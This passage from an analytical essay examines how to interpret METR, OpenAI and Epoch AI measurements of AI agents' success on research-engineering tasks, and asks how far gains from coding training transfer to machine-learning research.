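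Missing context may explain a large part of Naam's ratio. METR's testers, like the models, usually start a task without knowing the code, whereas an OpenAI researcher who estimates that a fix takes an hour may be picturing someone who knows it. As described earlier, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If the same difference held between METR's task times and OpenAI's, the ratio would shrink from 33 to roughly two to seven. A reasonable number of impossible tasks could account for the rest of the gap.

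That would not make the agents any more useful to OpenAI. A company wants to know how much of an experienced researcher's time an agent saves, so that time is the right unit. METR's horizons are still good for comparing models, but a six-hour horizon does not translate directly into six hours of an insider's work.

Passing a test is also easier than satisfying a colleague. If maintainers would reject half of the fixes that pass the tests, as METR found on SWE-bench, an agent with an 80% pass rate has a 40% acceptance rate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar gap at Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them have the highest ECI scores of any model.

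OpenAI's figures don't fully measure acceptance either. Its September classifier labelled a task as a success or failure only where it found evidence of the outcome. Suppose 100 tasks include 40 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 30 uncertain cases. Leaving out the uncertain cases gives a success rate of 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Agents may fail more often on the uncertain tasks, because a researcher who abandons a poor result may leave no record of why.

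The success rate also depends heavily on whether tasks completed with human help count. If more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed an intervention in October, the 35% that agents completed alone would imply a total success rate above 70%. An intervention might be a one-line answer to a question or an hour of debugging, so neither figure measures how much work the agent saved.

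Changes in delegation mainly affect the trend. At success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code, moving a tenth of all tasks from serving to monitoring would raise the average by 5.4 percentage points even if the agents did not improve. Producing the whole rise from 23% to 46% this way would require moving 43% of the tasks. That is a very large change for seven months, so the agents probably did improve. Researchers who trust an agent more may also give it harder problems, which would hide some of the improvement.

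The choice between public and internal models matters most for the acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. But the choice of models can't explain Naam's ratio. If OpenAI's researchers have early access to stronger models, their internal horizon should be longer than the one for public models, which makes the gap harder to explain.

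### What the figures imply about transfer

OpenAI's success rates by type of work are the most relevant to research engineering. Agents did best at watching training runs and much worse at writing fast, correct code for a system with millions of users, although practice at coding would suggest a different order. This is weak evidence that coding RL transfers well to running experiments, because noticing that a run has crashed is much easier than writing such code, and OpenAI may have trained its agents on monitoring directly.

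The low figure for serving code shows that high scores on coding benchmarks don't guarantee success on every kind of coding an AI company does. Some of the apparently weak transfer from coding to research may therefore be weak transfer from benchmark coding to difficult coding in general. A developer could separate the two by comparing a model's success on research and non-research tasks of similar length in the same codebase.

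The decline in requests for technical help fits the view that debugging skills transfer. Diagnosing why an experiment won't start is similar to fixing software, and the agent can confirm a fix by starting the experiment again. It would be more impressive if researchers had also stopped asking each other whether their results were believable, but OpenAI has not reported this.

An Epoch AI study of whether AI progress has sped up provides some evidence against broad transfer. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML, the test of unusual machine learning problems. If training on checkable code automatically made models better at machine learning, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too.

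There are two reasons for caution about this result. The models had no external tools on WeirdML, whereas developers have concentrated their recent RL on models that use tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in the trend. The result is better evidence that the gains depend on the setup than that they are limited to programming.

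METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks, so it is compatible with strong transfer, weak transfer or direct training on research tasks. METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration implies that Claude helps with real research engineering, because better models wouldn't otherwise arrive sooner. But the help could be mostly ordinary programming. A researcher who gets a working training script in ten minutes instead of a day can run more experiments, even if the model can't help design them.

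The pilot comes closest to a direct test of whether newer models are better at ML engineering. Its task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, requires both coding skill and some knowledge of how models train. People did clearly better with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, but Anthropic changed much more than the amount of coding RL between the two models. METR could repeat the experiment with one model before and after coding RL, and add a second task in which participants have to interpret conflicting results.

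OpenAI could learn even more by rerunning a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March. It could restore the code and data as they were and give every task to several models, including one from just before a round of coding RL and one from just after. The researchers who set the tasks could judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Because the tasks would stay the same, changes in what researchers delegate could no longer affect the comparison.
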